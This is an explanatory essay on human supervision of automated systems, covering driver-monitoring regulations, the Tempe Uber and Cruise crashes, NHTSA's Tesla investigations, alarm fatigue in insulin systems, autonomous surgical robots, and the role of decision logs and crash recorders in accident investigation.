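Watching for something that almost never happens is also hard. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a well-motivated person can't keep a close watch on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour, and that operators lose the practice they would need in an emergency. UNECE's introduction to UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance systems, warns that drivers will trust a better system more and supervise it less.

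### What a car can find out about its driver

Older cars detect the driver's hands by measuring the slight twisting force they put on the steering wheel. This check can miss a relaxed hand, and a weight hung on the wheel can fool it. Newer wheels sense touch. Cameras estimate where the driver is looking, how the head is turned and how far the eyelids have closed. They usually use infrared light so that they work at night.

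Regulation 171 requires cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The 2024 text sets deadlines for the car to respond when the driver keeps looking away at speeds above 10 km/h. The last column shows how far the car would travel in that time at 130 km/h.

| Time looking away | What the car must have done by then | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Asked the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Repeated the request more strongly, with a sound or vibration | 289 m |
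| 13 s | Told the driver to take control immediately | 469 m |
| 18 s | Started bringing the car to a safe stop | 650 m |

Makers can act sooner, and a car that forces more than one such stop must keep the system off until the car is restarted. These limits still let a car keep driving for up to 18 seconds while its driver looks away. In most of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA timed, described below, the hazard was visible for less than ten seconds.

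Under the regulation, a driver who glances back at the road can count as re-engaged after only 200 milliseconds. Although a camera can register the driver's eyes that quickly, the driver would hardly have time to understand a junction. However, the regulation requires manufacturers to address repeated brief glances away, for example by requiring a longer look at the road next time.

The harder problem is a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else. UNECE concedes that the monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The monitoring instead measures conditions that attention requires, such as eyes on the road, but a driver who is looking at the road can still fail to notice a van.

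Drivers also learn how their monitor works. IIHS, the American insurers' institute, followed 14 people for a month as they drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. Fewer warnings escalated over the month, because the drivers responded sooner. But they also did other things more often around the time of the warnings, which suggests that they had learned the warning sequence and were using their phones between warnings. In 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards on 11 of 14 driver assistance systems as poor.

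### A handover with a clock

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 system that lets the driver look away while it drives on a motorway. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a transition demand. It must escalate the demand within four seconds and normally keep driving for at least ten seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it slows to a stop, braking at no more than 4 m/s² in most cases.

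At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Ten seconds is comfortably more than the median driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study needed to take over, but less than the slowest needed, so the automatic stop is an essential part of the design. The car must also check that somebody could respond. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate movement, within the last 30 seconds, so it can detect a sleeping driver before the driver has to take over.

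The driver has a different job under each regulation. Under Regulation 171, the driver has to catch whatever the software misses, which could happen at any time. Under Regulation 157, the software must handle a sudden obstacle itself, including by emergency braking, and asks the driver to take over only for problems it can foresee or manage for ten seconds. This arrangement is weakest when the software doesn't recognise a danger, because it then doesn't alert the driver, who may be watching a film.

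The definition of a completed handover is still unsettled in later rules. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, proposed changes to UN Regulation 185 and its global counterpart, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The car would have to cancel the handover and fall back to a safe state if the person isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out. To count as suitably engaged, the person would need to have responded appropriately to the transition and be looking at the right things. The car would also switch off any film it was showing once the handover starts, and gradually reduce its control as the person takes over.

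### Tempe, March 2018

In the best-documented failure of supervision, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about ten at night. A paid operator was behind the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
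|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Saw a bicycle fully in its path, too late to steer around, and held back from braking |
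| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The system didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it kept changing its classification of the woman crossing the road. Each time it did, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore never registered that something had been moving steadily towards the car's lane for several seconds. When the system first detected her, the car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 mph, and could have stopped in about 28 metres.

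The pause between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds before impact was deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so they suppressed emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. If full braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the system was designed to alert the operator and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to reduce the damage. If the brakes had reached full strength immediately at 1.2 seconds, the car would have hit her at roughly 17 mph instead of 39.

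The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the factory braking on. The braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

So preventing the crash depended on the operator, who was streaming a television programme on a phone. She had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg and braked afterwards.

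The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one the previous autumn. Its cameras pointed at the operators and could have shown that its main safeguard wasn't working, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB also cited Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

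### What American investigators found in Teslas

Uber's operator was an employee on a test drive, whereas Tesla sells driver assistance systems that ordinary drivers must supervise. Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, also handles junctions and city streets.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use, and set aside about half as unrelated or impossible to assess. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit more slowly, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Thirteen of those crashes were fatal.

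The timing data are unusually direct evidence about supervision. For 109 crashes, investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten in 19. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 82% of the incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact. Those drivers had met Tesla's attention criteria at the time, so the monitoring system had failed to detect that they weren't supervising.

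The investigators also called Tesla an outlier among carmakers. Its automated steering resisted drivers who tried to correct it and then switched off, while competitors' systems let the driver steer and resumed automatically afterwards. Tesla's design discourages drivers from taking part in the steering. But a crash investigation doesn't include the errors that drivers caught in time, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how often supervision fails.

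In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over 2 million cars to strengthen the warnings and controls. By January 2026 it had installed the update on 98.8% of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Four months after the recall, 20 further crashes led NHTSA to ask whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy for a driver to reverse.

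Two newer investigations concern FSD. One covers 3.2 million vehicles and has reached the stage NHTSA must complete before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. It began with crashes in which glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras' view, and the software either didn't detect the problem or warned the driver only just before the crash. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. By Tesla's analysis, an updated warning system might have made a difference in three. In July NHTSA told Tesla that the drivers may not have known the system was impaired. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks how much time passes between the system detecting poor visibility, alerting the driver and disengaging, which is needed for a comparison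 with human takeover times.

The other investigation is about sudden mistakes. It opened in October 2025 with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, of FSD making errors such as running red lights and entering opposing lanes. In *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), NHTSA asks whether such moves "forestall the driver's supervision" by leaving no time for it. If a car waits properly at a red light and then sets off while it is still red, an attentive driver has perhaps a second or two to intervene.

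In April 2026 NHTSA closed an inquiry into a Tesla feature that moves the car remotely, because the incidents were infrequent and minor, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Drivers can intervene wrongly. NTSB confirmed in July that the driver had overridden FSD in one fatal crash, according to Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). But in September a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works at all after people had filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep, according to Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026).

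### The Dutch approval and its critics

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must keep them ready. The car tracks their eyes and temporarily locks them out of the system if they are persistently inattentive. RDW's head of type approvals said the monitoring is stricter than in the American version, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026).

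The authority examined the system for more than 18 months, using over 1,000 of its own test runs and data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving. It normally requires makers to report once a year but has asked Tesla to report every month. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, reports that nearly 40,000 cars had covered about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents".

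This is encouraging, but it's early. The explanation doesn't define "relevant incident", and 24 million kilometres (about 15 million miles) is too short a distance to tell us much about deaths. Even at the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, drivers would cause an average of only 0.16 deaths over that distance. The comparison behind the approval also set ordinary recent Teslas against test cars with FSD, and the people in those test cars presumably supervised the system more carefully than a commuter would in the second year of ownership.

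RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable, so the NHTSA investigations don't show that the Dutch cars have the same faults. By the same reasoning, billions of miles driven in America wouldn't be evidence that the Dutch cars are safe.

Finland's authority, Traficom (2026), has published the most careful doubts. It thinks well of the system overall and accepts that it often makes safer decisions than a person. But it questions whether drivers can do the job the approval gives them, and it regards their monitoring and intervention as the main way of managing the system's risk. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to take hold of it before steering, and the wheel may be turning or, in some models, awkwardly shaped. The system can also react faster than a human, so a driver who waits to see a mistake may be too late and has to anticipate it. Traficom has asked about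 this on slippery roads and when overtaking on bends.

The Finns also questioned a setting that let the car exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. In November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut that to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Scrutiny by other authorities can evidently change a product after one authority has approved it.

Part of the dispute is about evidence outsiders can't see. ETSC cites a 15 June Reuters report that Tesla had shown European regulators misleading safety data. RDW replies that its own experts checked how Tesla collected and analysed its figures, but it can't release commercially sensitive material. Both statements could be true, and outsiders can't tell how much the disputed figures mattered.

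EU-wide approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software needs a vote of the member states, with at least 15 of them (55%) in favour. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of states in favour to 12, by one count (Prior, 2026, *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*). The vote may come on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), and the product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. The new name is a modest safety measure, since people may supervise a car less if its name implies that it drives itself.

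### Alarms in the night

An automated insulin system does much of its work while its supervisor is asleep, so it needs alarms to wake them for problems such as low glucose, a lost sensor, a blocked tube or a flat battery. The software is conventional, but a system with a learned controller would also need to wake its supervisor.

Alarm fatigue is the habit of ignoring alarms because so few of them matter. Suppose someone wearing a medical sensor gets three alarms a week at night, or 156 a year, and only two a year need urgent action. Many of the rest may happen because the wearer is lying on the sensor, which can make it read falsely low. A person who has learned this and silences 30% of alarms without looking will miss an emergency about every 20 months on average.

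Some people give up on automated insulin delivery. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world* (Berget et al., 2020) followed 92 young people who started on Medtronic's 670G, an early system known for frequent alarms and requests for finger-prick tests. Automation was running 65% of the time in the first month and 51% in the sixth, and 30% of the group had stopped using it altogether. Alarms weren't the only reason, but they can't protect someone who has stopped using the system.

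The wearer hears fewer alarms, and has more reason to take each one seriously, if the controller acts first. For example, it can suspend insulin when it predicts low glucose and sound the alarm only if glucose keeps falling. This doesn't work for a blocked tube, because the controller keeps ordering insulin that never reaches the wearer. The only sign may be glucose that stays high, which a tired person can easily mistake for the effect of a late dinner.

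The alarm also has to reach someone. In February 2025 the FDA warned that people who use a phone with their diabetes device could miss critical alerts because of a software update, a new pair of headphones or silent mode.

### Surgeons watching a robot

Most surgical robots only copy the surgeon's hand movements, so there is nothing to supervise. A few experimental ones perform steps by themselves. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on recordings of people working on pig gallbladders. One model takes in the camera images and outputs the next step in plain language, such as gripping the duct, and a second model turns that instruction into movement. The first model can also output corrections when the second goes wrong, and a surgeon can give spoken instructions in place of the first model's.

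The robot clipped and cut the duct and artery on eight gallbladders it hadn't seen before, a 17-step task, without human help. The result is impressive, but eight successes out of eight rule out only failure rates above about 31%, at 95% confidence. The organs had also been removed from the animals, so nothing bled or moved with breathing.

A surgeon supervising a robot in a living patient would face the same problem as a driver, but over smaller distances. If an instrument moves at 10 mm a second and the surgeon takes one second to react, the instrument will have travelled a centimetre by then, more than the width of a normal bile duct. Engineers can give the surgeon more time by slowing the robot down, but that isn't really an option for a car on a motorway.

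Surgery also has natural places to stop. The robot could work under supervision while it moves tissue aside, then wait for approval before each cut, because nobody can undo a cut. With an earlier robot from Johns Hopkins, which stitched the intestines of live pigs, the operator approved the stitching plan first. But stopping isn't always safe. If a robot freezes with a clip half closed on a bleeding artery, the surgeon has a worse problem than before.

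### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that supervision often protects the system more than the public. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled, which protects the machine's reputation.

Tempe fits this fairly well. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, whose engineers had suppressed the braking and whose managers had removed the second operator. The remaining operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Experiments suggest that the public also tends to put more of the blame on the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed the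 machine less when its human partner had also erred. Regulation 171 assigns responsibility to the driver in advance, whatever the system does.

The argument has exceptions, since American courts and regulators have sometimes put responsibility back on the maker. According to Gizmodo's *3 million Teslas get one step closer to a recall*, a judge in March 2026 upheld a $243 million verdict that held Tesla partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash, though the driver was also at fault. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA likewise treated foreseeable misuse as a defect in the car. The human supervisor can also deserve blame. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

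The case for monitored supervision is that two imperfect checks can be better than one. Suppose the software misses 10 dangerous situations in every 10,000, and an ordinary driver working alone misses 5. A supervisor who catches 90% of the software's misses reduces the total to 1. If the same person relaxes and catches only 40%, the total is 6, one more than the driver would miss without automation. The supervisor has to catch more than 50% for the automation to make the car safer, and good driver monitoring can determine whether that happens.

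Nobody has published that catch rate for cars on sale, and the indirect evidence is mixed. RDW says strict monitoring makes FSD Supervised at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. ETSC told European ministers that independent research had found no evidence that this kind of assistance adds any benefit beyond the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. It also said that no public evidence supported RDW's claim that correct use makes roads safer. IIHS reached a similar view of partial automation in 2024.

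Makers could estimate the rate by replaying their customers' takeovers in simulation, as Waymo did with its safety drivers' takeovers. They would also have to count the cases where the driver had too little time to react. Eye tracking can't help in those cases, and it's hard to see why the driver should be held responsible for them.

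## Decision logs and what they show after an accident

A decision log is a time-stamped record of what a system sensed, decided and did, and of the instructions people gave it. When a supervised car hits something, the driver and the maker often disagree about the last few seconds, and the log can settle part of that disagreement. Investigators used one to reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second. When nobody is at the wheel, the driving system "could be the only witness of a collision event", according to SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021). A log can also help engineers find which gate failed and repair it.

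### A log of one braking event

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian walks out from behind a van, 24 metres ahead. The taxi hits her at about 17 km/h. The table is an invented log of the event, with times in seconds from the moment she comes into view. For each field, the last column gives a question that an outside investigator couldn't answer without it.

| Time | Field | Entry | Question without an answer |
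|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Synchronized clock | All computers agree to 0.001 s | In what order did things happen? |
| Throughout | Software version | 8.4.1 | Which software should engineers test, and which other cars run it? |
| 0.00 | Sensor inputs | Camera and lidar recordings of the scene | Could the sensors pick her up? |
| 0.30 | Detected objects | Unknown object 20 m ahead, crossing | Did the software detect her, and as what? |
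| 0.40 | Chosen and rejected actions | Chosen: steer around. Rejected: full braking, because a lorry is close behind | Did the planner consider braking? |
| 0.45 | Monitor intervention | Blocked the path and substituted full braking | Did the planner or the monitor decide to brake? |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | Actuator response | Braking ordered at 0.50, car slowing at 6 m/s² from 0.70 | Did the brakes respond promptly? |
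| 3.1 to 9.0 | Human messages | Car asks whether to pull over, remote agent answers "stay" | Did the car stay put because of a person's advice? |

With that braking the car needs 16 metres to stop, so it would have stopped short of her if the brakes had taken hold by 0.57 seconds instead of 0.70. Detection took 0.30 seconds, the planner and monitor took 0.20, and the brakes took 0.20, so a response 0.13 seconds faster at any of these stages might have prevented the collision. The brakes would appear to have responded instantly if their computer's clock were 0.2 seconds slow, and to have taken 0.40 seconds if it were 0.2 seconds fast.

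The planner rejected braking because of the lorry, so engineers should look at how it weighs a rear-end crash against hitting someone. Rejected actions are easy to leave out of a log, but without this one the planner would seem to have overlooked braking, which could lead engineers to make the wrong repair.

The log should also store what each person saw. In the Austin school bus case, investigators know that the remote agent answered "No", but they can't tell from the answer alone whether the stop arms were visible on the agent's screen.

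Developers can take part of the list from published guidance. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2020) recommends 39 data elements, 25 taken or adapted from older standards and 14 specific to driverless vehicles.

### What the law requires a car to record

Most new American cars have an event data recorder. Federal law doesn't require one, but the regulation 49 CFR Part 563 specifies what a recorder in a light vehicle must store. The data include speed, accelerator position, whether the brake was on, seat belt use and when the airbags went off. Traditionally the recorder has kept five seconds of data from before the crash, sampled twice a second. A rule that NHTSA issued in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second, and originally gave makers until September 2027 to comply.

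The recorder has to store an event only if an airbag or similar device goes off, or if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. If the invented taxi weighs 1,800 kg and the pedestrian 75 kg, hitting her slows it by about 0.7 km/h. Braking slows it by another 3.2 km/h in that time. The total is less than half the threshold, so the recorder doesn't have to store anything about a collision that could have broken her leg. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), written for the British government, makes the same point about pedestrians and cyclists.

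UN Regulation 160 on crash recorders excludes the date, time and location of the event, according to the text on EUR-Lex. In March 2026, the group revising it chose a rate of ten samples a second instead of two, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Industry objected to the burden, while regulators wanted the detail to reconstruct accidents.

UN Regulation 185 requires driverless cars to have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which makes two kinds of record. The first is a running list of time-stamped events, such as the driving system switching on or off, the car leaving its operating conditions, and a fallback starting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. The second is a detailed recording of the car's motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision.

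That detailed recording includes images. In April 2026 the UN's recorder group agreed to make them mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a revised version of the amendments before the June vote. In the invented crash, the pedestrian appears 2.24 seconds before the impact, so the images would start almost 5 seconds before she appears and end just after the remote agent's reply.

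The new rules don't require the car to record when someone disables the driving system remotely, according to a British list of problems that GlobalAutoRegs summarised in October. In February, the recorder group also left open whether the storage must resist fire. A battery fire caused by a crash could destroy the record of that crash.

### What starts a recording

If a car's sensors produce one gigabyte a second, ten hours of driving produces 36,000 gigabytes. Keeping all of it is impractical, but saving only the 14 seconds around a triggering event takes 14 gigabytes. Someone has to decide in advance which events trigger a recording, and a poor choice leaves the investigator with no record of the accident.

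A collision is the obvious trigger for recording, though even that can be hard for a vehicle to detect. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from the carmakers' and suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA, argues that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash in a lorry. A deceleration trigger would also fire too often for the vehicle to store several months of detailed recordings.

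Recording near misses is more contentious. They are much more common than crashes and could reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 that recording start when the time to collision becomes too short, and the two associations submitted their own position on the idea. The recorder group has postponed near misses to a second phase of work. In March 2026 it still had to clarify what a near miss is and how recording one would improve safety.

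Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the closing speed. If a car brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and stops 2 metres behind a queue, its time to collision drops to about 1.15 seconds. A trigger set at 1.5 seconds would fire at every ordinary stop like this, while one set at 1 second would not. Neither would catch a car that passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist at full speed, because their paths never cross.

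The Commission has tested the measure on American recordings of human drivers that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judging by the figures on GlobalAutoRegs, time to collision would rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time, and distance to the vehicle ahead would do so 88% of the time. Those are respectable scores for comparing pairs, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most recordings triggered by these measures would still be false alarms. The Japanese Digital Agency's *Study of Social Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in the AI Era* records a similar concern that indiscriminate collection would leave a mass of unnecessary data and still miss something important.

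A company could reduce the problem by letting several weak signs trigger a short recording and deleting most recordings after review. Whoever reviews them then decides which near misses the regulator can learn about.

### Who can read it

Under a 2015 US federal law, crash recorder data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Other people generally need the owner's or lessee's consent or a court order, with exceptions that include federal safety investigations. Part 563 also requires carmakers to ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is on sale. Neither rule gives owners the much more detailed data that some cars upload to their makers' servers.

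Chen and Hynd expect authorised parties to be able to retrieve data from the UN's new storage system in a secure, standard format. It is less clear who counts as authorised and how easily they must be able to get the data. In May the recorder group planned to submit guidance in July on the phrase "readily accessible". The British list in October still included unspecified references in the provisions on retrieving data.

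Governments and companies also have different uses for the record. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party had earlier agreed that its main purposes are to monitor safety and to identify when the automated system was in control, with liability a permissible use but not the aim. In Britain, though, the entry showing who was in control may decide who pays. Chen and Hynd explain that if the automated system was driving, the company behind it would be liable instead of the person on board. That gives the company a financial interest in a record stored in its own product, which is a good reason to require protection against tampering.

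### Pumps, beams and Article 12

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system after sale. Other articles require companies to keep them for at least six months. The Act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their physical traits, so a maker of radiotherapy software that uses machine learning would have to decide which fields to record. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, the logging requirement doesn't apply directly to cars or conventional insulin controllers.

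FDA is more specific about conventional pumps that take commands from a separate controller. The pump must store critical events, including the commands it received, the confirmations it sent back, and any malfunctions and alerts. If a patient gets too much insulin, investigators can use these entries to tell whether the controller commanded too much or the pump delivered more than commanded. The entries are less useful when the patient gets too little. A pump records how far its motor moved, so if the tube has slipped out of the skin, the log shows 0.30 units delivered although the patient received none.

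Radiotherapy departments keep the plan, the organ outlines, the calculated dose and a record of each session. Some Varian machines also save the planned and actual positions of the metal leaves that shape the beam, 50 times a second. The "actual" positions come from the machine's own sensors, so if one of these is badly calibrated, the log will show no error even though the beam is slightly the wrong shape.

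For a plan adapted on the day, the department would need to store the AI's original outline as well as the clinician's final version. With only the final version, nobody can tell whether the clinician made an error or missed one the software had made.

### From what to why

In the invented log, the detector received a camera image and output "unknown object". If the software used written rules, an engineer could look up the rule that produced this result. A neural network produces it through millions of multiplications, using numbers set during training. Engineers could log every multiplication and still not find a step that corresponds to a reason, such as "the shadow hid her legs".

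Engineers can learn more by replaying the recorded inputs. The first run should use the same software version and inputs. If the network now detects the pedestrian it missed, the cause may have been a hardware fault or a late image, and retraining the network would be the wrong fix. If the mistake recurs, the engineers can change one thing at a time. Suppose the network detects the pedestrian 0.2 seconds sooner when they remove the van's shadow from the images, and 0.2 seconds would have been enough to prevent the collision. Then the shadow evidently contributed to the collision.

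One such run doesn't show that the network has trouble with shadows in general, so the engineers would have to try other shadows and other pedestrians. Editing the picture may also introduce other oddities that affect the network's output. If the network stores information from earlier images, the run has to start with the same stored information. For example, if it uses the last 10 seconds of images, a recording that begins 7 seconds before the crash isn't enough to reproduce its state exactly.

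Some tools produce a heat map of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the network. These maps can be persuasive even when they are uninformative. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned numbers with random ones and found that some methods still produced much the same maps, which means those maps did not show what the network had learned.

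Intermediate outputs narrow the search for the cause. Engineers can start with perception if the pedestrian is missing from the list of detected objects, or with the planner if she is on it. A pure end-to-end system has no such list. In response to Japan's questions at the UN, governments and industry broadly agreed that explanations matter but that end-to-end systems shouldn't be a special case, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan now proposes to look further at explainability as a basis for finding causes and correcting them. It's not obvious that current methods can provide such a basis, and a requirement to log some intermediate outputs might be easier to enforce.

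### San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side on a green light at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the road ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but ran her over. The Nissan's driver fled.

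The Cruise car detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by pulling over out of traffic, so the car started moving again with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because its diagnostics detected a problem with a wheel, which had been spinning against her legs. She survived with serious injuries.

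The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't classify or track them. The raw images showed that the car's own entry, "side impact", was wrong. Someone who had only that entry would have concluded that pulling over was sensible.

Cruise had the images within hours. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day, according to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. In meetings with several agencies, Cruise's staff tried to play the full video but didn't mention the dragging aloud, and a bad internet connection interrupted some of the showings. Cruise gave reporters an account that blamed the Nissan. Its written crash report to NHTSA,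 filed that same day, left out the dragging, and so did an update ten days later.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that employees had set out to deceive them. The consequences were severe anyway:

- California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled 950 cars in November to change how they respond after a collision.
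- The California Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500 in June 2024.
- It agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million that September over the incomplete reports.
- In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution for three years.

The three fines total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company that was spending well over $1 billion a year. Losing the permits mattered far more to Cruise. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

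### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

Within minutes of the crash, the Tesla uploaded a package of data and video to the company's servers and deleted its own copy. The police and later the families' lawyers asked for the data, but for years Tesla said it didn't have the package. Experts working for the families then recovered traces from the car's computer, including evidence of the upload, and Tesla found the file on its servers. Its lawyers said the company had made a mistake and denied that it had hidden anything.

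The missing file affected which questions a jury could answer. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control, and Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible. An ordinary crash recorder stores the accelerator position, so its data would have been good evidence for Tesla's argument. The uploaded package also had data from Autopilot, which the families' expert used to argue that the software had detected the SUV and a person beside it but had not warned McGee.

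In August 2025 the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and $200 million in punitive damages brought its total to $243 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict in 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal, so the amount could still change.

The families got the data because they could pay specialists to examine the car's computer and could go to court. Most people in a crash have neither the money nor any reason to suspect that such a file exists. Requiring cars to notify their owners when they upload a crash file would be an inexpensive improvement.

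### What regulators hear about

Regulators see few complete logs and rely mostly on reports that companies write. NHTSA collects crash reports under a standing order it first issued in 2021, and FDA collects reports of harm and malfunctions involving medical devices.

| | NHTSA crash reports | FDA device reports |
|---|---|---|
| What a company must report | Crashes above set thresholds, if automation was on within 30 seconds before impact | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recurred |
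| Usual deadline | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for lesser ones with automated driving systems | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| What the public may not see | Software version, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account | Names and other details of patients, and trade secrets |
| What tends to be missing | Crashes the company never learns about, near misses, and miles driven | Harm that nobody connects with the device, and the number of devices in use |

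Companies may ask NHTSA to keep some fields confidential, including the software version and the written account. Outsiders need the software version to tell whether an update made things worse, and the written account to repeat the kind of case-by-case reading that the IIHS researchers did for Waymo.

Crash counts also depend on how well a company's cars are connected. A maker whose cars upload data automatically will learn about more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so its cars can look more dangerous just because it collects more data. Automatic uploads don't guarantee prompt reports. In August 2025 NHTSA began asking why Tesla had filed many of its reports months after the crashes. According to the agency, Tesla blamed a problem in its data collection and said it had fixed it.

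NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one. They no longer have to report minor crashes of automated cars that cause less than $1,000 of property damage, and a Level 2 crash is no longer reportable just because a car had to be towed. The longer deadline is reasonable because it gives engineers time to check the log before anyone describes the crash, although haste wasn't the problem at Cruise. Dropping minor crashes saves work but removes some of the events most like near misses.

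The order also needs periodic clearance from the White House budget office. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) proposed a three-year extension of its approval to collect the reports, with the streamlined requirements. After receiving 14 comments, NHTSA asked for a three-year "reinstatement" instead, which suggests the old approval had expired in the meantime.

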